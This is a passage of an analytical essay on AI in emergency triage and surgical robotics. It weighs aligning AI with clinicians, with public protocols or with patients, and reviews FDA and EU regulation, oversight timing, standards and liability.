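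Kitware gives 85% as the second phase's target, up from 60%, and describes it as a preference for aligned over baseline systems. Participants were choosing between two machines, so the figure doesn't mean that medics would hand over 85% of their decisions. But Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes the same target as the proportion of human decisions delegated to AI, which is a much stronger claim. The programme's main finding is the title of a journal article from October 2025, *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems* (2025).

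The finding is plausible because people tend to trust those who agree with them, but for the same reason it is weak evidence that the trust is justified. Turek (2024), in *DARPA’s In the Moment (ITM) Program*, hopes that an alignment score can establish appropriate trust. But a medic who underestimates the severity of chest wounds would tend to trust an AI that made the same mistake. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that delegation should depend on an agent's accuracy and available actions as well as its values. Trusting a system with every kind of problem would require near-perfect values and complete confidence in its knowledge.

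### Matching the individual clinician

Supporters of matching the AI to the clinician can point out that a medic who hands over part of a job needs to know what the AI will do. If she treats one casualty while the AI directs a less experienced soldier, they have no time to discuss priorities, so their work fits together only if the AI shares hers. The medic is also responsible for the result, and where experts disagree, her view is as defensible as anyone's. In Mastrianni and colleagues' study of trauma decisions, a senior surgeon said that many such decisions are "based on values and not data". He trusted his colleagues because he knew how they had trained, but he did not have the same confidence in the AI.

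Some clinicians' values are prejudices. In their prompt for low fairness, Hu and colleagues tell the model to favour people of high social status and members of its own group, and say its reasoning "should reflect your prejudices". That is reasonable in an experiment on what steering can do, but a hospital shouldn't offer it as a setting. In a test by Ravichandran and colleagues, a car had injured a thief and a person who had tried to stop him. The unsteered model treated the thief first because his injuries were worse. When they steered it towards moral desert, it treated the other person first, citing greater "moral merit". The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to decide the order of treatment for wounded soldiers, so an AI that copied a medic's preference for her own unit could break the law of war.

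Defenders can reply that developers should copy a clinician's attributes only where reasonable experts differ, such as on whether to stay with a patient or search for others. This is a good answer, but someone other than the clinician then has to decide which attributes qualify, and that is already a step towards a common protocol.

Matching also makes treatment depend on who is on duty. In the worked example, casualty A has a 10% chance of survival if the first medic's AI decides and 35% if the second's does. Human medics already differ in this way, but a hospital that knowingly programs the difference into an AI will find it harder to defend to A's family.

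### Following a public protocol

A fixed protocol treats similar patients alike, and the public can debate it before anyone is hurt. Auditors can check whether the software followed it, and staff can learn what to expect. A computer can easily apply rules like those in START, a protocol widely used in the United States. START gives top priority to adults who can't walk if they breathe more than 30 times a minute, have no pulse at the wrist or can't follow simple commands.

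However, START would probably put both casualties in the top group and leave the medic to choose between them. A tie-breaking rule would have to favour saving the most lives, treating the sickest or some other goal. A protocol therefore still contains a value judgement, but makes it public. It will also fit some patients badly, so clinicians need to be able to depart from it and record why.

A protocol that never mentions race can still treat racial groups unequally. Pulse oximeters, for example, tend to read too high in people with darker skin. If a rule gives urgent priority to patients with oxygen saturation below 92% and the device reads two points too high, a patient whose true level is 91% reads as 93% and waits. *From Military to Healthcare* (Oniani, Hilsman and colleagues, 2023) warns that biased algorithms can give some groups less care.

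Overall accuracy can hide poor performance in a smaller group of patients. If software misses 5% of emergencies in a group of 900 patients and 20% in a group of 100, it misses only 6.5% overall. Developers should therefore report missed emergencies and waiting times for each group, along with the number of patients behind each figure. This is far from normal practice in surgical AI. Maheta, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *AI Trustworthiness in the Perioperative Period for Patients with Serious Illness*, reviewed 81 studies, mostly of software that predicts patient outcomes, and found only two that explicitly addressed racial or ethnic disparities.

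### Following the patient's wishes

The patient has the strongest claim to decide, because the patient's life and health are at stake. A competent adult can refuse life-saving treatment even if every doctor disagrees. Patients also know better than anyone what kind of life they would find worth living. The quality-of-life attribute in Cohn and colleagues' work measures how much weight a medic gives to patients' later functioning, which is a poor substitute for asking the patients.

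But patients' wishes can determine only which treatments each person receives, not who goes first, because both casualties presumably want to go first. The three positions therefore conflict less than they seem. A sensible system would respect any valid refusal, use a public protocol to set priorities, and leave close calls to the clinician in charge, who keeps the final say as a surgeon does over a robot. Matching the clinician's profile would then be useful mainly for breaking ties, where it can do the least damage.

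McVay and colleagues mention that their methods could be used in decision support for patient advocates, to bring patients' lifestyles and treatment priorities into medical decisions. This might work well before planned surgery, when patients could answer 40 probes at home and correct a profile that looked wrong, but emergency patients usually haven't answered any probes.

### When the patient is unconscious

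In most countries, doctors may treat an unconscious patient without consent if delay would risk death or serious harm and they know of no valid refusal. The justification is that most people would want the treatment. This extends fairly easily to AI advice that a clinician checks. It is much less convincing for an unproven system that acts alone, since many people might refuse that if asked. American rules for emergency research without consent require researchers to consult the community and inform the public beforehand, which seems a good model for early trials of such systems.

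Software can easily misread a do-not-resuscitate order. The order means that staff should not attempt cardiopulmonary resuscitation if the heart stops. It does not rule out other care, such as stopping a bleed, giving oxygen or operating, so a triage program that treated it as a sign of low priority would deny patients care they had never refused. The order is harder to apply in surgery because anaesthetic drugs can stop the heart in ways that are often quickly reversible. Under American anaesthetists' guidance, the team should therefore review the order with the patient or a representative before the operation, instead of suspending it automatically. The AI needs the result of that review as well as the original order.

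If no record of the patient's wishes exists, the system should report this and support standard emergency treatment. It should not guess them from the patient's age, religion or ethnicity. Even if 80% of similar people would refuse a treatment, a system that assumed refusal would wrongly withhold it from the other 20%, who might die as a result.

Disputed records need more care. Suppose a patient's heart stops, and the AI finds a do-not-resuscitate order with the right name but the wrong date of birth. If wrongly withholding resuscitation is *r* times as bad as wrongly giving it, the team should withhold it only when the probability that the order is valid exceeds *r*/(1 + *r*). If *r* is 9, the team must be more than 90% sure. Staff can also stop resuscitation if someone confirms the order, but they can't undo several minutes without treatment. The AI should therefore immediately show the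 team leader the order and the mismatch, and the team should normally start resuscitation while someone checks.

This default should not apply every time someone raises a doubt. If a patient carries a clear, signed refusal of blood transfusion, a relative's disagreement alone does not normally override it. But if the relative says the patient withdrew the refusal last week, it may no longer be valid. Software can display the document, its date and the objection, but a clinician has to judge whether the objection is credible. If there is time, the team should call a senior doctor or the hospital's ethics or legal service.

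A hospital can't tell an unconscious patient about the AI beforehand, so it should publish which systems it uses and tell the patient or family afterwards. According to the University of Michigan's *The algorithm will see you now?*, many respondents in a study of attitudes to medical AI were comfortable with it as a tool but not as the only decision-maker. A useful disclosure would therefore explain what the AI recommended, who made the decision and whether the team followed the advice. In triage, the hospital also owes this explanation to the patient who had to wait, or to the family if that patient died.

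## Rules for autonomous medical devices in the United States and Europe

In the United States, the FDA decides which medical AI systems a manufacturer may sell. In the European Union, all but the lowest-risk devices need a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a national government has appointed to inspect them. Officials in both places are still deciding what to require of devices that act autonomously.

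### Three routes to the American market

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Most devices in Class II, the middle class, reach the market through a process called 510(k). The manufacturer must show that its device has the same intended use as a similar device already legally on sale, called the predicate, and is as safe and effective. The new device can use different technology if that raises no different questions about safety. The FDA often accepts bench tests as evidence, so many AI devices, including version 3 of TruDi, reach hospitals without a trial on patients.

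A new type of device has no predicate. If its risk is low or moderate, the manufacturer can file a De Novo request, as the maker of the Hypotension Prediction Index did. When the FDA grants the request, it also sets the conditions that later devices of that type must meet. Those devices can use the first as their predicate.

High-risk (Class III) devices normally need premarket approval. The manufacturer has to show with its own evidence, which nearly always includes clinical trials, that the device is safe and effective. Sedasys went through this process.

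Surgical robots have mostly taken the easier FDA review route. The agency's 2015 workshop notice, *Robotically-Assisted Surgical Devices*, puts them in Class II. Yang and colleagues expected the FDA to move some future robots into Class III as they became more autonomous.

The 510(k) is defensible because a company that improves an instrument's handle shouldn't have to repeat a trial, and a trial large enough to detect rare injuries might need tens of thousands of patients. But small differences between devices can add up. If each new device could make 10% more errors than its predicate, the error rate would nearly double after seven generations (1.1⁷ ≈ 1.95). FDA reviewers can prevent this by asking for accuracy figures as well as a comparison with the predicate. It is harder for them to judge from that comparison how a new feature will change what the surgeon relies on.

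American law exempts some decision-support software from authorisation if the clinician can independently review the basis for its advice. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* notes that the FDA kept a similar distinction in its January 2026 guidance. The 2022 version treated urgency as a reason to regulate the software, because a clinician in a hurry may not have time for the review. That seems right, and whether the clinician has time to review the reasons should matter more than whether the software displays them.

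### The draft guidance on surgical robots

In September 2026 the FDA published draft guidance on what manufacturers should submit for robotically assisted surgical devices. It runs to 50 pages, according to Kelly (2026), in *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*. The FDA wants evidence on:

- stability and latency, the delay between a command and the movement
- control of the instruments' motion and position
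- the surgeon's view
- software, wireless links and cybersecurity
- sterilisation
- clinical data, labelling and training

FDA guidance isn't binding, but a company that ignores it can expect questions. The agency wants to finish this guidance quickly and has made it one of its top priorities for the fiscal year that ends in September 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

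Industry and patient groups want changes to the FDA's guidance on robotic surgery devices. *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, describes requests to limit the cybersecurity requirements, align the document with the FDA's other guidance and answer questions about animal testing and simulation. The Advanced Medical Technology Association, which represents manufacturers, asked for more risk-based and less prescriptive guidance in a letter of 23 November, according to Targeted News Service.

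Manufacturers' objection to prescriptive rules is reasonable, since tests written for current consoles may not suit future robots. Their request on cybersecurity is harder to accept for any robot on a network, especially one with a wire inside a patient's brain. The answer on simulation may matter most for autonomous robots, because engineers can run thousands of simulated operations but only a few on live animals.

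The FDA is considering robots with autonomous or remote capabilities separately, so a company developing one can't assume that meeting the September draft will be enough. The agency scheduled a public workshop on these robots for 2 and 3 December 2026. According to the FDA's *Evaluating Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous Capabilities* (2026), the workshop is meant to learn from users' experience and exchange ideas that can help the agency weigh benefits and risks. The FDA doesn't seem to have published a record of the discussion yet.

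(FDA pages now also use the term "Super Intelligence", or SI, because an executive order told federal agencies to adopt it in place of "artificial intelligence". The term implies nothing about ability. A blood pressure alarm with some machine learning inside would qualify.)

One argument for autonomy, made in an FDA presentation for a US military medical research symposium (MHSRS), is that closed-loop ventilators could let staff look after more patients in a pandemic. But each patient would then get less supervision, which is the usual safeguard. If a nurse who watched two ventilators now watches six, each patient gets a third as much attention, and the ventilators have to be safe with that little supervision. A manufacturer that claims this benefit should therefore test the device with the higher number of patients per staff member.

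### Two axes of risk

In August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on AI that produces new text, images or other content. The FDA says the paper is neither guidance nor a change of policy. The comment period closed on 19 October.

It is unclear whether any such device is already on sale. MedTech Dive reported that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. But Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) names UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025. Innolitics, a consultancy that sells help with FDA submissions, describes UpDoc as a conversational interface around a fixed protocol, so the disagreement may be about whether that counts as regulated use of generative AI.

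The FDA proposes to judge each function of a device on two axes. The first is what the function does. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists four levels: non-directive information, information that directs an action, action under a clinician's supervision, and fully autonomous action. The second axis is how bad the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output, from limited to severe.

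In one of the FDA examples given in Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*, a score for the risk of a future heart attack or similar event is non-directive, while a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care directs an action. In another, autonomously prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat is less risky than autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. According to Innolitics, a manufacturer can't make advice less directive by adding "talk to your doctor".

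Three systems from earlier sections show how the grid might work. The FDA hasn't placed any of them on it. They aren't the chatbots the FDA mainly has in mind, but the axes don't depend on the technology.

| System | Activity | Consequence of an error | What would move it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypotension Prediction Index | Non-directive when it shows a number, action-directing when the pop-up suggests treatment | Moderate, because the monitor also shows the actual pressure | Connecting it to a drug pump |
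| AI Clinician | Action-directing, because it recommends a dose | Severe | Letting a pump give the dose automatically |
| SRT-H, the gallbladder robot | Action under supervision | Severe, because it could cut the wrong duct | Removing the surgeon |

The grid is an improvement on the six levels of autonomy, which leave out the consequences of an error. But it has no axis for time. Suppose *e* is the chance that an output is wrong, *m* is the chance that nobody corrects it in time, and *s* is the harm that follows. The expected harm is then

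*e* × *m* × *s*

The consequence axis corresponds to *s*, and the activity axis corresponds roughly to *m*. In the earlier estimate for sepsis advice, doctors with several minutes to think let through about one dangerous dose in every 300 recommendations. If they had only ten seconds and missed 80% of the dangerous doses (an invented figure) instead of 17%, the rate would be about one in 66. If a machine gave the dose by itself, the rate would be one in 53. On these numbers, advice in an emergency is much closer to autonomous action than to ordinary advice, although the grid puts it two levels below autonomous action. The FDA could fix this by moving a function up the activity axis when the clinician has too little time to check it.

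The law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA's paper also doesn't set the evidence needed for each part of the grid or explain how the grid relates to the three device classes. It doesn't settle which functions are devices, either. Covington thinks formal policy could take months or years. For AI devices in general, the FDA published a discussion paper in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance came years later.

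### Examining a device like a doctor

The FDA is considering assessing generative AI in a way similar to how medical students are assessed, because its possible inputs, like the patients a student might see, are too many to test. Students pass exams, work under supervision and face further checks in practice. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* quotes the agency as saying it would adapt this approach to device law.

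The exam is a set of benchmarks. Innolitics counts ten elements, including clinical knowledge, dose calculations, performance across patient groups, and whether the device reports uncertainty. Two are especially relevant to emergencies. One measures how quickly the device recognises danger and calls for help, and penalises needless alarms as well as missed ones. The other tests systems that carry out several steps on their own and checks, among other things, whether they stop for human approval before an action that can't be undone. A surgical robot that asked the surgeon to confirm the target before each cut would do well on that check.

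The device then undergoes what the FDA calls clinical confirmation. Innolitics lists five methods for this, and the last column of the table describes what each could show about the device's users.

| Method | What happens | Evidence about users |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | The device processes past patients' data | None |
| Shadow deployment | It processes current patients' data, but staff don't see the output | None |
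| Standardised patients | Trained actors play patients | Some, if clinicians take part |
| Clinician adjudication | Clinicians judge the output on real cases | Little, because judges aren't treating the patient |
| Prospective study | Staff use the device in care, sometimes in a randomised trial | Direct |

The FDA doesn't expect every device to need a prospective study, which is sensible for software that suggests a cream for poison ivy but could be a mistake for emergency alerts. Copenhagen's cardiac arrest software would probably have passed evaluation by the first two methods, yet it helped dispatchers very little. A company could at least run a simulation with full teams and realistic time pressure, which would cost much less than a trial.

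The FDA wants to evaluate the finished device as people will use it, which avoids the common mistake of evaluating only the underlying language model. However, this still evaluates the device rather than the team it is part of.

The comparison with doctors is also weak in some respects. A doctor who can answer hard questions about kidney failure can nearly always answer easy ones, so examiners can test a few topics and infer the rest. Language models have much more uneven abilities. Their training data may also have included a public benchmark, a problem the FDA acknowledges. Unlike a doctor, a device repeats the same mistake in every hospital that bought it.

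For questions without a single right answer, one option is to set the device's pass mark at the performance of a median clinician. By definition, half of all clinicians are at least that good, so a device that only just passes could help a hospital with no specialist but make care worse in one with several good ones. The pass mark should therefore depend on where the manufacturer wants to sell the device. Lenz points out that a pass mark normally comes from the device's design requirements, and that the FDA doesn't explain how to write those for a device whose output varies.

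### More uncertainty before sale, more monitoring after

The most important question in the paper is probably whether the FDA should accept "greater premarket uncertainty" in return for more monitoring once a device is in use, in words that Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) quotes. Innolitics strongly favours the trade. It argues that a premarket study measures one version of the software in one group of patients, whereas monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. (Its clients would save money, and it has lobbied for the idea since 2024.)

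Trials before sale cannot reliably find a fault that injures one patient in 10,000. A trial of 1,000 patients would miss it 90% of the time. Surgeons performed over 3.1 million operations with da Vinci robots in 2025, according to MedDeviceGuide's *Robotic Surgery Devices*, and at that volume such a fault would injure about 310 people a year.

The trade looks worse for a less widely used device. Suppose surgeons use a robot in 5,000 operations a year and it injures one patient in 500, or ten a year. If hospitals report one in ten injuries and investigators wait for five reports, the investigation starts after five years and 50 injuries. The trade is therefore reasonable only if the device automatically counts its uses, faults and takeovers. The disputes over TruDi showed that voluntary reports are not enough. The trade is also better suited to mistakes that staff can correct than to mistakes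 that kill within minutes.

Lenz notes that the FDA has suggested similar trades before but has been reluctant to make them in practice. The agency does accept that its current evidence is thin. In September 2025 it asked for advice on measuring how AI devices perform in real use, including what should trigger a reassessment, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Medical Device Network's *FDA seeks industry feedback on AI medical device safety monitoring* reports that it asked because manufacturers evaluate many of these devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which can't predict how they will behave in a changing hospital. Longer monitoring won't help if it tracks the wrong measure, and SAGES (2025), an American society of surgeons, adds that developers often choose measures that correlate poorly with patients' outcomes.

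### Updates after approval

A manufacturer that significantly changes a cleared device normally has to make a new submission to the FDA. For AI software, that could mean a submission each time the company retrains the model. The alternative is a predetermined change control plan, in which the company describes in advance which changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what results would stop the release. If the FDA agrees to the plan, the company can make those changes without a new submission. Covington dates the first such plans to 2020, several years before Congress authorised them.

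A plan for a blood pressure predictor might let the company retrain the model on data from new hospitals, as long as the retrained model misses no more episodes and raises no more false alarms than before. Connecting the predictor to a pump would be outside the plan, because that changes what the device does.

Comparing each update only with the previous version can let a device's performance decline gradually. If each update may miss one more episode in a hundred than the version before it, five updates can add five missed episodes in a hundred. The FDA's idea of testing a modified device on the same capabilities as in the original assessment would prevent this decline, as long as the company compares the results with the original scores. But a company that keeps using the same test questions will gradually fit its software to them, so some questions have to be new and secret each time.

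Many devices will also depend on a language model from another company, and that company may change the model without warning. The FDA says the device manufacturer remains responsible for evaluating the finished product, and asks how manufacturers could detect such changes. Manufacturers could, for example, sign contracts that require the developer to keep the old version available until they have tested the new one. The agency also suggests that model developers voluntarily file confidential information about their models, and device manufacturers could then cite those filings. Developers have little reason to do this, as the FDA acknowledges when it asks about the idea.

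### Human oversight in European law

European device law already covers surgical AI. The Medical Device Regulation places software that informs treatment decisions in a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm, and in the highest, Class III, if it could cause death or irreversible damage. Closed-loop treatment systems are generally Class III too.

The AI Act adds duties. An AI system is high-risk under the Act if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and needs a notified body's assessment. That includes nearly every system described in the earlier sections that a company might sell in Europe. The notified body is supposed to check both sets of rules in one procedure, and the manufacturer can keep one set of technical documents for both.

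Article 14 requires the manufacturer to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

1. understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
2. remain aware of automation bias
3. interpret the output correctly
4. ignore, override or reverse the output
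5. interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state

Hospitals, for their part, must give the job to people with the necessary training and authority.

These duties don't apply to medical devices yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus had postponed the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for uses that the AI Act lists itself, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety law, such as medical devices. The listed uses include software that ranks emergency calls or triages emergency patients, so a dispatch system like Copenhagen's could face the duties eight months before a surgical robot does. The dates may change again, because in December 2025 the European Commission proposed that the high-risk rules should no longer apply directly to medical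 devices.

### Can anyone oversee a decision that takes seconds?

Oversight works only if the person has time for it. If the supervisor needs *n* seconds to notice an error, *d* to decide what to do and *a* to act, the supervisor can prevent the harm only when

*n* + *d* + *a* < *w*

where *w* is the time between the first visible sign of the error and the injury. Suppose a surgeon needs two seconds to notice that a robot has reached for the wrong duct, one to decide and one to press the stop. If the scissors close 1.5 seconds after the mistake becomes visible, the button is useless, however well trained the surgeon is.

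Article 14 doesn't necessarily forbid such a robot, because the Act lets the oversight measures vary with the risk, the autonomy and the context. The manufacturer can also make *w* longer by having the robot pause for approval before each cut, as SRT-H could. Where waiting would harm the patient, as with a pump that adjusts noradrenaline every few seconds, a person can't approve each decision. The anaesthetist can still choose the target and the maximum dose, watch the trend and take over. A manufacturer should describe this as oversight of the system and its limits instead of claiming that a human checks each dose.

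A surgical robot may have no safe way to stop partway through an action, as in the earlier example of a half-closed clip on an artery. The Act requires the stop button to bring the system to a safe state but leaves the manufacturer to determine what that state is.

Approval before each step can also become a formality. A surgeon who has confirmed 17 correct targets in every operation for a year may approve a wrong one just as quickly. Manufacturers could measure this by planting wrong targets in a simulator and reporting how many surgeons catch in time. A regulator could then set a minimum catch rate, which would be much easier to enforce than Article 14's general demand for effective oversight.

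### International standards

ISO 14971 is the main standard for managing risk in medical devices. Under it, the manufacturer lists the hazards, estimates the probability and severity of the harm each could cause, reduces the risks, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Lenz sees the same logic in the FDA's two axes, where more autonomy makes an error more likely to cause harm.

Engineers often estimate the probability of harm by multiplying the chance that a dangerous situation arises by the chance that it then hurts someone. If a pressure sensor slips in one operation in 200, and one slip in 20 harms the patient before anyone notices, the harm occurs once in 4,000 operations. For a new AI system, the chance of the dangerous situation may be unknown. Engineers can then judge the risk by severity alone, which for a robot near an artery means basing it on the worst injury the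 robot could cause.

ISO 14971 also ranks the ways to reduce risk. A design that removes the hazard comes first, followed by protective measures in the device, and then warnings and training. Telling the surgeon to watch carefully for a dangerous error therefore ranks below building a limit into the device, such as a maximum infusion rate or a forbidden zone around the bile duct.

More specific standards include IEC 80601-2-77, which sets safety requirements for robotically assisted surgical equipment, and IEC 60601-1-10, which covers closed-loop control. They help most with physical faults that engineers can define in advance, such as an arm that moves without a command. A robot that moves smoothly and accurately but clips the wrong duct could still pass many of the tests in these standards.

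### Who is liable when a supervised system errs?

*The role and risks of AI in the future of surgical robotics*, the Hamlyn Symposium's outline for a panel discussion, also raises Jacobs's question of who would be responsible for the harm. More than one party can be liable for the same injury.

A surgeon is negligent if they do something a reasonably careful surgeon wouldn't, such as using the robot on a patient its instructions exclude. A hospital can be liable for its employees' mistakes and for its own, such as poor maintenance or training. Liability for poor training could matter a good deal in the United States, where FDA's *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems* leaves it to doctors and hospitals to make sure surgeons have the right training and credentials. A manufacturer is liable for a defective product or an inadequate warning.

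In the United States, a device's route to market also affects whether patients can sue its manufacturer. The Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that premarket approval blocks many claims under state law, reasoning that a jury shouldn't overrule the FDA's detailed review. Devices cleared through a 510(k) generally don't have this protection. If the FDA moves autonomous robots into Class III and requires premarket approval, patients will have better evidence about the robots before treatment. But they may find it harder to sue the manufacturer if they are injured, which would give their lawyers more reason to sue the surgeon.

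The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured patient doesn't have to prove negligence. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. The court can also presume a defect if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is likely.

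Evidence may still disappear, because the AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically but sets a minimum of only six months for keeping the logs. One of the stroke patients in the TruDi lawsuits went to court more than six months after her operation. Hospitals should keep the logs at least until the patient's deadline for bringing a claim has passed.

The main objection to relying on a supervisor is that the nearest human gets blamed for failures they couldn't have prevented. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that crumples to protect the people inside. Here the surgeon takes the blame, which protects the manufacturer. In the rabbit experiment, a surgeon who needed five seconds to react couldn't have stopped any of the robot's cuts, but a lawyer could still point out that the surgeon was in charge and had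 a stop button.

Defenders of the present rules reply that the surgeon chose to use the robot, and that the threat of a lawsuit keeps supervisors alert. The first point is fair when the surgeon had a real choice and knew how the robot fails. The threat of a lawsuit helps only if an alert supervisor could have stopped the error. An error that is over in two seconds is too fast for that, and the threat may simply persuade careful surgeons not to supervise robots.

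It would be fairer to base liability on who had control. Before the first operation, the manufacturer and the hospital could record which errors the supervising surgeon is expected to catch, how much time the surgeon has to catch each one, and what share of surgeons caught it in testing. The surgeon would be liable for approving the wrong duct despite a clear view and enough time, and the manufacturer for errors that hardly any surgeons caught in the simulator. A contract can't take away a patient's right to sue the surgeon, but it can require the manufacturer to pay the damages. The test results would also help the surgeon show a court that having a stop button didn't mean the error could be stopped in time.
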